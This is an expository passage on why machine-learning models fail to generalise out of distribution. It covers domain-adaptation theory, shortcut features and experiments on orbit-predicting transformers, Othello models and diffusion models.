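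A cleverer algorithm could not get round this by studying the unlabelled photographs more closely. In a second new domain, the background might still be right 95 per cent of the time but shape only 10 per cent, for example because most cows had been disguised as camels and most camels as cows. The cues would again disagree in 86 per cent of photographs, and every combination of shape and background would be exactly as common as in the first new domain. An algorithm given labelled photographs from training but only unlabelled cues from the new domain gets the same information in both cases, so it must give the same answers and will do badly in one of them.

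In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) considered three assumptions that might make transfer safe: that the correct label for a given input stays the same across domains (covariate shift), that the divergence between the domains' input distributions is small, and that λ, the lowest combined error a single hypothesis can achieve on both domains, is small. They proved that covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions are not enough to guarantee successful transfer for any algorithm that has no labelled examples from the target domain.

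One of their examples uses evenly spaced points along a line. The source domain contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. The learner must choose a cut-off and label everything below it 1. No point occurs in both domains, so no point's label changes and covariate shift holds. The points alternate between domains, so any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each, and the divergence is tiny. Yet a cut-off that labels every source point correctly gets almost every target point wrong. This happens because λ is large, since no single cut-off works well in both domains.

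According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), when either the divergence or λ may be large, a learner's error can exceed one half, which is worse than a coin toss, with a probability that also exceeds one half. A popular remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new domain, but this can also fail. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues constructed pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, and showed that re-weighting greatly improves the result on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

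Stronger assumptions about how the domains are related help, but Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong ones, the total number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target domain, which are often cheap to collect.

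These worst-case results show that every algorithm will fail on some pair of domains, but not how often such pairs occur in practice. The impossibility paper acknowledges that adaptation clearly works for animals, people and many machine-learning applications. The theorems rule out a guarantee based only on the training data and the algorithm, without any assumption about how the two domains are related.

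### When the right feature would have been enough

In the cow-and-camel calculation, the learner favored the background because it was more accurate than shape. Accuracy cannot explain why trained networks also rely on backgrounds when shape alone would give a perfect score.

One common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to use the simplest predictive feature. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A network can measure how green a picture is with a single weighted sum over its pixels, but to recognise a hump it must combine many edges in the right arrangement. If every training cow stood on grass, the network could reach a perfect score using greenness before it had learned much about humps. Little error would then remain, so further training would change the weights little.

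The usual theoretical model of simplicity bias, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, describe it, assumes that both features predict the label perfectly and that the misleading one is simpler, for example because a straight line can separate its values where the intended feature needs a curve. It doesn't cover a collection in which shape is just as simple and the background has exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore looked for failures in tasks that ought to be easy. They imposed five conditions:

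- The intended feature predicts the label perfectly in every domain.
- Its distribution is the same in every domain, so the new domain has no unfamiliar kinds of cow.
- Given the label, the misleading feature is independent of the intended one.
- The misleading feature has only two values in training, such as grass and sand.
- The two features reach the learner separately, so it doesn't have to disentangle them.

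The simplest task of this kind is to tell cows from camels in photographs using two features, shape and background. Shape is +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, while background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Most cows are on grass and most camels are on sand, with a few exceptions of each kind. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and answers "cow" if the total is positive. Given unlimited time, gradient descent on such data leads to the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. On these four kinds of photograph, that classifier gives the background a weight of exactly zero, however rare the exceptions are, so it seems that a change of background could not make it fail.

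Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons why this result fails. The first, which they call a geometric skew, appears when some animals are harder to recognise than others. Suppose the shape value is 1 for an easy cow and 0.1 for a difficult one (−1 and −0.1 for camels). Most animals stand on their usual background, and some of these are difficult. The few on the wrong background are all easy.

The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every cow a total of at least 1 and every camel a total of at most −1. A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 10, because the difficult cows have a shape value of only 0.1. Another classifier could give shape a weight of 1.82 and the background 0.82. A difficult cow on grass then gets 0.18 + 0.82 = 1, and an easy cow on sand gets 1.82 − 0.82 = 1. Every training photograph meets the conditions, and the overall size of the weights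 (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about 2 instead of 10. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the background. If a difficult cow later appears on sand, its total is 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64, and the classifier calls it a camel, although shape alone would have classified every animal correctly in both domains.

The general theorem uses a ratio r, the size of the weights needed to classify just the exceptions by the intended feature divided by the size needed to classify everything that way. The weight on the misleading feature must lie between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. In the example, r is 1/10, so the weight must lie between 0.37 and 9, and it is actually 0.82. As exceptions become rarer, r shrinks and the lower limit approaches 1, a weight large enough to overturn the answer on the hardest photographs. The upper limit falls to zero as exceptions become common and r approaches 1.

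The theorem relies on the observation that larger sets of examples need larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), but did not derive it. They suspect the reason is that larger sets contain more rare and difficult cases.

The second reason is a statistical skew. Even on the four simple kinds of photograph, where the max-margin classifier ignores the background, gradient descent takes extremely long to reach that classifier. At the first step, all examples count equally. If 95 per cent of backgrounds match the label, the push on the background's weight is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, almost as strong as the push of 1 on the weight for shape. Later steps correct this slowly because they shrink as the classifier's error shrinks. The background's influence relative to shape falls roughly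 in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, the influence that remains after 1,000 steps does not halve until step 1,000,000.

To separate the two effects in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a control set with two copies of every image, one in which an added feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the images in which the feature agreed until there were ten times as many of them. Exact copies don't make any image harder to classify, so this created a statistical skew without a geometric one. Networks trained on the skewed set still relied more on the added feature, for both the digits and the photographs. The same reasoning suggests that the common practice of balancing data by copying the exceptions removes the statistical skew but leaves the geometric one until the developer finds new exceptions, including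 difficult ones.

Nagarajan and colleagues also proved the reverse for their easy tasks, that linear classifiers trained this way don't rely on the misleading feature when both skews are absent. They don't claim this for deep networks or messier tasks, where each of the five conditions can fail in its own way. In one experiment, they trained a network on cat and dog photographs, most tinted blue and the rest green without regard to species, and then tested it on photographs that were all tinted green. Its accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the fall to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between the two colour channels, which would be hard to notice by looking at the photographs.

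### Features that predict nothing

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Contamination* that a network can fail in a new domain even if a developer removes every such correlation, including hidden ones.

They studied networks with two layers. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the input and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise (the "ReLU" function found in many networks). In their model of the data, core features fully determine the label, and background features are independent of it. The two kinds do not overlap, so the network does not have to separate them. Each background feature has a value between 0 and 1 in training. In the new domain these values become negative, while the core features stay the same.

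The failure comes from how such units learn. Suppose a unit starts out slightly more responsive to cows, and the background feature is brightness, which averages 0.5 for both animals. Each cow photograph pushes the unit's weights towards that photograph, so the weight on brightness rises by about 0.5 on average. Each camel photograph should push the weights the other way, lowering the brightness weight by 0.5 on average and cancelling the increase. But as the unit specialises in cows, it stops responding to camels, and a unit whose output is zero receives no correction. The increases therefore accumulate, and the cow detector becomes partly a brightness detector, even though brightness doesn't predict which animal is in the photograph.

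In bright photographs this does no harm, and the training error approaches zero. In the new domain, the negative brightness value lowers the unit's sum, and the unit may output zero even when the cow is clearly visible. It then loses the evidence from the cow's shape along with the brightness. Retraining only the last layer, one of the repairs tested on image classifiers, could not recover that evidence from a unit that outputs zero.

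Zhang and colleagues also proved that the effect disappears if the units simply pass on their sums, positive or negative, because the pushes from cows and camels then cancel. The effect is therefore a clear case of inductive bias, since changing the network's design changes the result on the same data. It would not appear in theories built on linear classifiers, including the one about skews. The proof covers only a simple network with a fixed last layer, but in simulations the effect also appeared with other activation functions and training methods.

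It is less certain whether feature contamination explains much of what goes wrong in large networks. Zhang and colleagues took networks that were robust to shifts after large-scale pre-training, and trained new networks of the same design to reproduce their internal representations. These students matched their teachers closely in the home domain, but gained only about half of their teachers' extra robustness over ordinary networks on a group of photographic tests, and less on two other collections. Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts can't account for the gap, since a student that copies its teacher's representation should copy any shortcuts too. But a student that agrees with its teacher on the training images may still have learned a different way of computing the answer, as D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification suggests. The experiment is consistent with feature contamination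 but doesn't rule out other explanations. It does show that when the examples come from one domain, training a student to match a robust teacher's representation is not enough to make it equally robust.

They conjecture that pre-training on very diverse data helps by arranging irrelevant features so that later layers can handle them linearly, rather than by removing them. They offer some preliminary evidence but no proof.

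### Learning what stays the same

A learner that cannot tell from one training domain which feature is reliable can be trained on several. Invariant learning keeps only the features whose link to the label is stable across those domains. Suppose half the cow and camel photographs come from a region where the background matches the label 98 per cent of the time, and half from a region where it matches 92 per cent of the time. In the pooled photographs the background matches 95 per cent of the time, as before, and ordinary training chooses it. But sand favours "camel" by 49 to 1 in the first region and only 11.5 to 1 in the second, while shape is equally reliable in both. An invariant learner would therefore drop the background, which would lower its accuracy by five percentage points in training but raise it by 85 in the new domain.

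Comparing regions helps only if the background matches the label at different rates in each. If it matched 95 per cent of the time in both, background would look as stable as shape, and adding more such regions would not help. The learner also has to find the stable features in practice. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that some training objectives designed for this purpose can produce representations that are not invariant. In benchmark comparisons, such methods have struggled to beat ordinary training.

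A related and very popular approach needs no labels from the new domain. It looks for internal features that have the same distribution in both domains, so that no one could tell from the features alone which domain a picture came from, and trains a classifier on them using the source labels. The 2009 bound seems to support this approach, since matching the features and training on the source labels make its first two terms small.

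The method can fail badly, as the cow-and-camel example shows. Half of the photographs in each domain have grass and half have sand, because the animals are equally common and have only swapped backgrounds. The background therefore passes the test perfectly, and so does shape on its own. The two together fail it because they conflict far more often in the new domain, so the method has to discard one. It keeps the background, which has the lower training error, and scores 5 per cent in the new domain.

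*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which aligning two domains prevents any single rule from working in both. The source inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, with the label 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with the labels reversed. Before alignment, the rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every input correctly in both domains. Adding 1 to every source number and subtracting 1 from every target number aligns the domains, so that both cover the range from 0 to 1. The value 0.75 could then have come from −0.25, which has the label 1, or from 1.75, which has the label 0. The labels conflict like this across the whole range, so any rule that is right about a value in one domain is wrong about it in the other. Its two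 error rates therefore always add up to 1, and reducing the source error raises the target error by the same amount. In terms of the bound, alignment has reduced the divergence to zero but raised λ from 0 to 1, and the learner cannot detect that rise from anything it observes.

When the proportions of the labels differ between domains, a classifier whose features have the same distribution in both cannot be perfect in both. Suppose half the animals in the source are cows. A classifier that is perfect on the source will then also answer "cow" half the time in the target. If 90 per cent of the target animals are cows, it must misclassify at least 40 per cent of the target animals. Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of this trade-off, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from it that methods that make the features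 match are "fundamentally flawed" when the label proportions differ. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) shows that forcing the features to match can also discard information needed to predict the label, and gives examples where ordinary training on the source alone does better.

These failures come from keeping the wrong thing constant, not from invariance itself. Developers can easily check without labels whether the distribution of features is stable across domains, but a stable distribution doesn't guarantee that the relationship between features and labels is stable too. Developers need that relationship to hold, and checking it requires labels from several domains.

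### Adapting to many changes

Knowing which links will stay stable comes close to knowing what causes what. Suppose the background matches the animal 95 per cent of the time, either because habitat determines which animals are present or because a photographer picks the backdrop after seeing the animal. Both explanations produce the same training photographs. Now suppose someone makes every background sand. If habitat determines the animals, 95 per cent of them will be camels, and an animal that looks like a cow will be a cow only about 32 per cent of the time. If the photographer picks the backdrop, half of the animals will still be cows, and one that looks like a cow will be a cow 90 per cent of the time. The best label for an animal that looks like a cow is therefore "camel" in the first case and "cow" in the second. A system that always gives the best answer must in some sense contain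 the information about which explanation is true.

Richens and Everitt (2024) turned this idea into a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A causal model consists of a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it can be used to predict the effects of an intervention. The shifts in the theorem are interventions that set a variable to a fixed value or transform it by a rule that ignores the other variables, and random mixtures of these. An agent's regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible one.

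The theorem applies to an agent that makes the best decision under every such shift. Its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects its score. If the agent's regret is small rather than zero, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions under these shifts.

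The reconstruction works by finding the point at which the agent changes its guess. Suppose an agent must guess, without looking, whether the next animal is a cow, and that cows make up an unknown share q of the animals. An experimenter lets nature choose the animal with probability p, otherwise supplies a camel, and tells the agent what p is. The chance of a cow is then p × q, and a perfect agent will switch from "cow" to "camel" when this falls below one half. If it switches at p = 0.8, then q must be 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, so the experimenter can work out q from the agent's guesses alone. The full proof uses similar switching points for the other variables and links, including ones that the agent never observes.

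The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not influence the parts of the world that determine its score. This holds for classification but not for most robots and game players, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. It excludes finely tuned environments in which some variable happens to make no difference to the expected score. The agent is told which shift has occurred, which strengthens the result because adapting to an unannounced shift is harder.

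The theorem's most demanding condition is that the shifts include interventions on every relevant variable. A system that is robust to fewer shifts may contain much less causal information. The shape rule, for example, scores 90 per cent however the backgrounds are swapped, masked or randomised, and no rule can score above 95. It therefore stays within five percentage points of the best possible score under every such change, yet it contains no information about why cows are usually found on grass. Good performance on a few shifted tests is thus weak evidence of a causal model. The theorem also does not cover changes that interventions do not naturally describe, such as the appearance of a new variable or a bias in which cases reach the system.

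Richens and Everitt show that the agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that its decisions across shifts, taken together, carry the same information as one. The agent need not store a causal graph or reason with one. The theorem also gives no reason to expect that ordinary training will produce such an agent. Both explanations for the backgrounds fit the same photographs, so no algorithm can tell them apart from those photographs alone, however strongly training rewards it for doing so. It would need data on what happens when somebody moves the camels, or a starting assumption that settles the question.

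## Experiments in simulated worlds with known rules

In a simulated world, an experimenter can move camels from a desert to a farm. She also knows which concepts produced the data, so she can give a trained model a new task that depends on one of them. This is hard with photographs, because nobody can list everything about a farm or a desert that determines what appears in the picture. For a planet orbiting a star under gravity, the list includes only the masses of the two bodies, their relative position and their relative velocity.

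### Accurate orbits and false laws of gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also explains much more. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

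Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the coordinates of every body at intervals of either a week or six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. Language models work with tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary, so they divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. The training data came to 20 billion tokens.

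The predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems not in the training data. R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, was above 0.9999. At 100 steps ahead, the average squared error was still about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last known position.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network could predict gravitational force. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a small new data set) to predict the forces on the planets of our solar system, using the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

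To find out what law, if any, the network was following, they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression to its predictions. This method searches for a formula that fits the data, using simple operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. Applying it to five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five do not include distance.

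For comparison, they built an "oracle" that received the true state of each system and estimated the force in a new state from the two most similar states in its training set. Although this predictor was crude, symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the labels and the search method were good enough to find the law from the right variables.

The comparison between the oracle and the transformer may be uneven because only the oracle received the masses. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the transformer could not have inferred that mass from the positions because it hardly affects the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses stay the same within a system, so a model with the right law could use those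 points to calculate the force at any other distance. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, where both bodies move noticeably. Symbolic regression on that network's predictions gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least falls with distance but is not Newton's law.

It is less clear that the network used a different law for each sample. All five formulas describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network. If those predictions follow no short formula, a search through short formulas may produce a different bad approximation each time. The safer conclusion is that training on orbits did not give the network Newton's law in a form that fine-tuning could use.

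### A test of what a model treats as the same

A network might represent the state of a solar system correctly and still be bad at computing force, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test called an inductive bias probe. The experimenter fine-tunes the model on many small data sets whose labels depend only on the true state of the world, then checks which new inputs the model treats alike. Unlike the probes described earlier, this test does not read the network's activations.

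The simplest of these worlds is a line of numbered positions. A walker starts at position 1, and each token moves it right (R), moves it left (L) or makes it stay (S). The sequences R and RS both end at position 2, while RR and RRS both end at position 3. Suppose the experimenter gives positions 2 and 3 each a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes a model on the labels of R and RRS, and asks it to label all four sequences. She repeats this for all four ways of labelling the two positions.

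A model that tracks position will give RS the same label as R, and RR the same label as RRS. A model that looks only at the last token will do the opposite, because R and RR both end in R. The probe has one measure for each way of going wrong. R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is based on how often the model gives the same answer to two inputs in the same state. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is based on how often it gives different answers to inputs in different states. Even a perfect model gives different answers to the two positions only half the time, because their random labels match in the other half, so the scores are rescaled to make 1 perfect:

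| What the model does | Same answer within a position | Different answers across positions | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tracks position | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| uses the last token | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0.5 |
| always answers 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show why one measure is not enough.

Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to predict the walker's next move. With five positions on the line, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The other three designs also keep a running memory, and all three beat the transformer on both measures. Because all five networks were trained on the same data, the difference comes from inductive bias.

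They repeated the test with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any line of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. The network receives only the list of squares played, so it has to work out from the whole sequence who owns each disc. After training on 20 million games, the transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. Its R-IB was 0.70 and its D-IB was 0.62. A transformer fine-tuned on the same small tasks with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore made the transformer no better at treating equivalent boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart.

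The network tended to confuse different boards that allow exactly the same next moves. Its training had only required it to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues calculated a D-IB of 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. They found a similar gap in all five types of network and in the walker's world. When they fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, the board they produced was often wrong but still allowed the right set of moves.

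This may also explain why the scores in the walker's world fell as the line got longer. The legal moves depend only on whether the walker is at one end, at the other end, or in between. On a line of three positions, each position has its own set of legal moves, but on a line of five, the three middle positions share one. A network that groups situations by their legal moves would do well on the short line and badly on the long one.

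In Othello, the set of legal moves is a domain-specific feature. It is enough for predicting the next move, but not for answering a question such as who is winning. Training on Othello still helped a lot with such questions. After fine-tuning, the transformer that had this training could tell which player had more discs 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that did not. Models that did better on the probe also tended to do better on these tasks, although this correlation is based on only five types of network.

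### The board inside the Othello model

Earlier work on Othello seemed to show that transformers learn the board. The best-known model, OthelloGPT, has 25 million weights and chooses legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues used probes to recover the full board from OthelloGPT's activations. They then changed the activations to match an edited board, for example one with a single disc flipped, and the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Later work found that even a linear probe could recover the board if it labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

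The editing experiment is strong evidence because it shows that the model uses its representation of the board to choose moves. It does not contradict the results of Vafa and colleagues, who tested something else. *MetaOthello* (2026) gives a common definition of a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. OthelloGPT seems to roughly meet this definition. But a model can represent the board and use that representation to predict moves, and still rely on something else when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

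Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, help to explain how both results can be true. They asked why a network would track a square that has no effect on the next legal move, and found three ways in which training can shape such a feature. The first and most direct is by improving the network's prediction of the next move, which only favors tracking squares that matter for that move. Second, later predictions can also use what the network computed at this point in the game, so training also favors storing information early. Third, a transformer uses the same weights at every move, so whatever it learns for moves where a square matters also operates at moves where the square doesn't matter.

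Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer on random games and measured how much each of these effects contributed. The direct effect helped the network represent squares that mattered for the next move and made no detectable difference to the others. The two indirect effects helped it represent squares that did not matter. As a result, probes could read the irrelevant squares better than chance, but less well than the relevant ones. The network therefore encodes more than a list of legal moves, but it represents the board least well where the training task least required it.

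### Changing the design of the orbit model

Vafa and colleagues showed that their orbit model lacked Newton's law, but they did not explain why. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the 7,000 coordinate bins. The network stores each bin as a list of 768 numbers, which are random at the start of training, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe on the trained model that Vafa's group had released to try to recover each bin's true coordinate from its list of numbers. The R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurry clouds in the model's representation of space. Without a good representation of positions, the network could not reliably compute distances, and so could not compute gravity either.

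In a simpler world of one-dimensional waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the map, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore multiplies the error by about 2.5, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to bring the error back to its original level.

The bins may also have been too wide to show much of gravity's effect. They covered 100 astronomical units (AU, the average distance between the Earth and the sun), so each was about 0.014 AU wide. The sun's pull changes the Earth's movement from one week to the next by about 0.015 AU, or about one bin, and Jupiter's by about 0.0005 AU, far less than one bin.

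The network can also take the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up when the network predicted from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every training set size they tried.

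Even then, the network did not learn Newton's law. It learned ellipses. Liu and colleagues suspected that this was because it could see too much of the past. In Newtonian mechanics, if the time steps are short, the next position depends only on the last two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's movement in a straight line, and the last one adds the effect of gravity. A network that sees only two positions has little choice but to work out the last term. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve. Liu and colleagues trained networks of both kinds and used linear probes to look for forces and for the parameters of the ellipse, such as its length and width:

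| Positions the network sees | R² for forces | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the longer context also predicted future positions more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer comparing the two networks' predictions would choose the one that fits ellipses. As with the cows and camels, the most accurate rule in the training domain is not the one most likely to work elsewhere. Ellipses are correct for every orbit in this simulated world, but they would fail if a second star passed by.

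Liu and colleagues only "speculate" that the force-based network would generalise further. They did not test either network in a changed world or repeat the fine-tuning experiment. Their simplified world has one planet, a sun of fixed mass and a single time interval, so force depends only on position and the network needs no concept of mass. Their evidence comes from linear probes, which have the limits described earlier. Comparing the two contexts helps with these limits, because both networks received the current position, yet the probe left about 10 per cent of the variation in force unexplained in one and 0.1 per cent in the other.

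Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) did test transfer in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the 7,000 bins and a transformer of about the same size, but trained it on systems with a single planet and changed other parts of the design. In the version that learned forces best, the network predicted the planet's movement relative to its star, and an extra training objective encouraged its internal state to change in step with that movement. They then fine-tuned it with 25 force labels per orbit and scored the direction of its predicted forces, where 1 is perfect and 0 is at a right angle to the true force. The average score was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. When they doubled the mass of the star without further training, this version scored 0.41 and the plain network 0.27.

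The change in design helped, and some of the benefit carried over to a changed world, but the predicted forces were still far from correct. These figures also come from one pre-training run per design. A different version, which used the geometry of pairs of bodies, predicted ordinary orbits best. For another version, Christou and colleagues trained the network to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as positions. This cut the average squared error of its forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 AU² over five runs, but the results were mixed when they fine-tuned it on forces. Versions with better forecasts did not reliably have a better concept of force.

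### Perfect transfer without the intended concept

The orbit experiments test whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new question. In *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) studied the simpler question of whether a network can combine familiar concepts in new ways. They built two worlds in the style of ARC, a set of puzzles on coloured grids, and trained networks separately for each world. The network receives a picture of one object and a signal for one of two actions, and has to draw the result. In the Translate world, the actions move the object in one of two directions, and in the Rotate world, they turn it by 90 or 180 degrees.

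Shape, colour and action each had two possible values, which makes eight combinations. The training set contained four of them: a starting combination and the three that differ from it in one respect. If the starting combination is a blue square moving up, the training set also includes red squares moving up, blue triangles moving up and blue squares moving left. It leaves out combinations such as a red square moving left, which differs in two respects, and a red triangle moving left, which differs in all three.

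In this example, every red object in the training set moves up, so a network can ignore the signal whenever the object is red. A convolutional network, one of the standard designs, made this kind of mistake in the Translate world. When two properties had changed, it usually drew the right object but moved it in the direction that kind of object had moved in training.

Three standard designs did well on new examples of the four training combinations. In the Translate world, when two properties differed, the transformer got about 40 per cent of the pictures right and the other two got no more than 10 per cent. When all three differed, none of them got any pictures right. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis also designed a network that copies whole columns and rows of pixels from the input to the output. It got 100 per cent in both cases.

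In the Rotate world, however, the same design solved only some of the pictures with two changes and failed when all three properties differed. When Dimitriadis and Samothrakis plotted which pixels the network copied together, they saw blocks of rows and columns, and nothing that corresponded to the whole object. Moving an object keeps its rows and columns together, but rotating it by 90 degrees turns columns into rows. The network's design suited only one of the two worlds, much as Lisp suited mathematics in AM.

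Dimitriadis and Samothrakis argue that a perfect score on new combinations is not enough to show that a network has learned reusable concepts of objects and actions. This seems right, though one could reply that "shift everything by five pixels" is a good concept of moving, and that the network applied it correctly to objects it had never seen move that way. The failures are also hard to attribute to the standard designs alone, because all the networks trained on the same four combinations, a very narrow dataset, and had little tuning.

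### Concepts that a prompt does not reach

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, used a similar design to study diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators, and got a more hopeful result. They trained small models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then prompted them to generate small blue circles, which were not in the training pictures.

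Early in training, the models produced images close to one of the familiar classes. The class depended on the concept signal, Park and colleagues' term for how much the picture changes when the concept changes. When the difference in size was large and the contrast in colour was weak, the models learned size first, so they produced a small red circle when asked for a small blue one. They learned colour faster when the contrast between red and blue was stronger.

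After about 8,000 training steps, some of the five models could draw small blue circles almost perfectly with ordinary prompts, while others still failed. But Park and colleagues could get all five to draw them correctly after about 6,000 steps, either by specifying a stronger blue than any in the training data or by adjusting the model's internal activations in the direction that corresponded to blue. Neither method worked before about 6,000 steps.

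The models therefore had separate concepts of size and colour well before they could use them in response to an ordinary prompt. This resembles the readout explanation, except that the fault lay between the prompt and the concept. Park and colleagues confirmed this by taking the prompt-processing part of the fully trained model and putting it into earlier versions of the same model. With this change, the model could draw the right picture from an ordinary prompt at about the same stage of training as with the other two methods.

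Vague descriptions in the training data made the problem worse. Park and colleagues trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and removed the word "red" from some of the triangle descriptions. The more often they removed it, the more the models treated red as part of being a triangle. When asked for a blue triangle, the models produced a purple one and eventually a red one. The researchers compare this with a commercial-scale image generator that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one, presumably because people rarely write that a strawberry is red.

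The researchers also tried photographs of celebrities, with women in hats as the missing combination. Ordinary prompts never reliably produced a woman in a hat in 2 million training steps, but adjusting the model's activations did so from about 500,000 steps. Someone evaluating the model with ordinary prompts alone would have wrongly concluded that it could not combine the two attributes. This suggests the effect is not limited to coloured circles, although the experiment still tested only two simple attributes in a small model.

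### From small models to large ones

The orbit model is small, but it is enough to show that near-perfect prediction does not guarantee a concept that transfers, however well larger models do. It is much weaker evidence about how often large models fail. The results changed considerably when researchers changed the bins, the noise or the length of the context, so they partly reflect particular designs.

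The training data are also very different. The orbit model was trained only on undisturbed orbits, so it was never rewarded for predicting what would happen if something pushed a planet. Richens and Everitt's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect it to learn a causal model. A large language model is trained on text about rockets, tides and collisions, and on many explanations of Newton's law, so if it fails on a problem about gravity, it has probably failed to apply the concept rather than to discover it.

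Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this with three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked them to predict the remaining forces. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun, but called the forces "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor.

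The problem is easy for someone who thinks of gravity. The masses within a system do not change, so the force multiplied by the squared distance should be constant. In Vafa and colleagues' example prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) at one labelled point, with a force of about 0.00002908. The squared distance is about 728, so the product is about 0.0212, and the next labelled point also gives 0.0212. Dividing this number by the squared distance at any other point gives the missing force.

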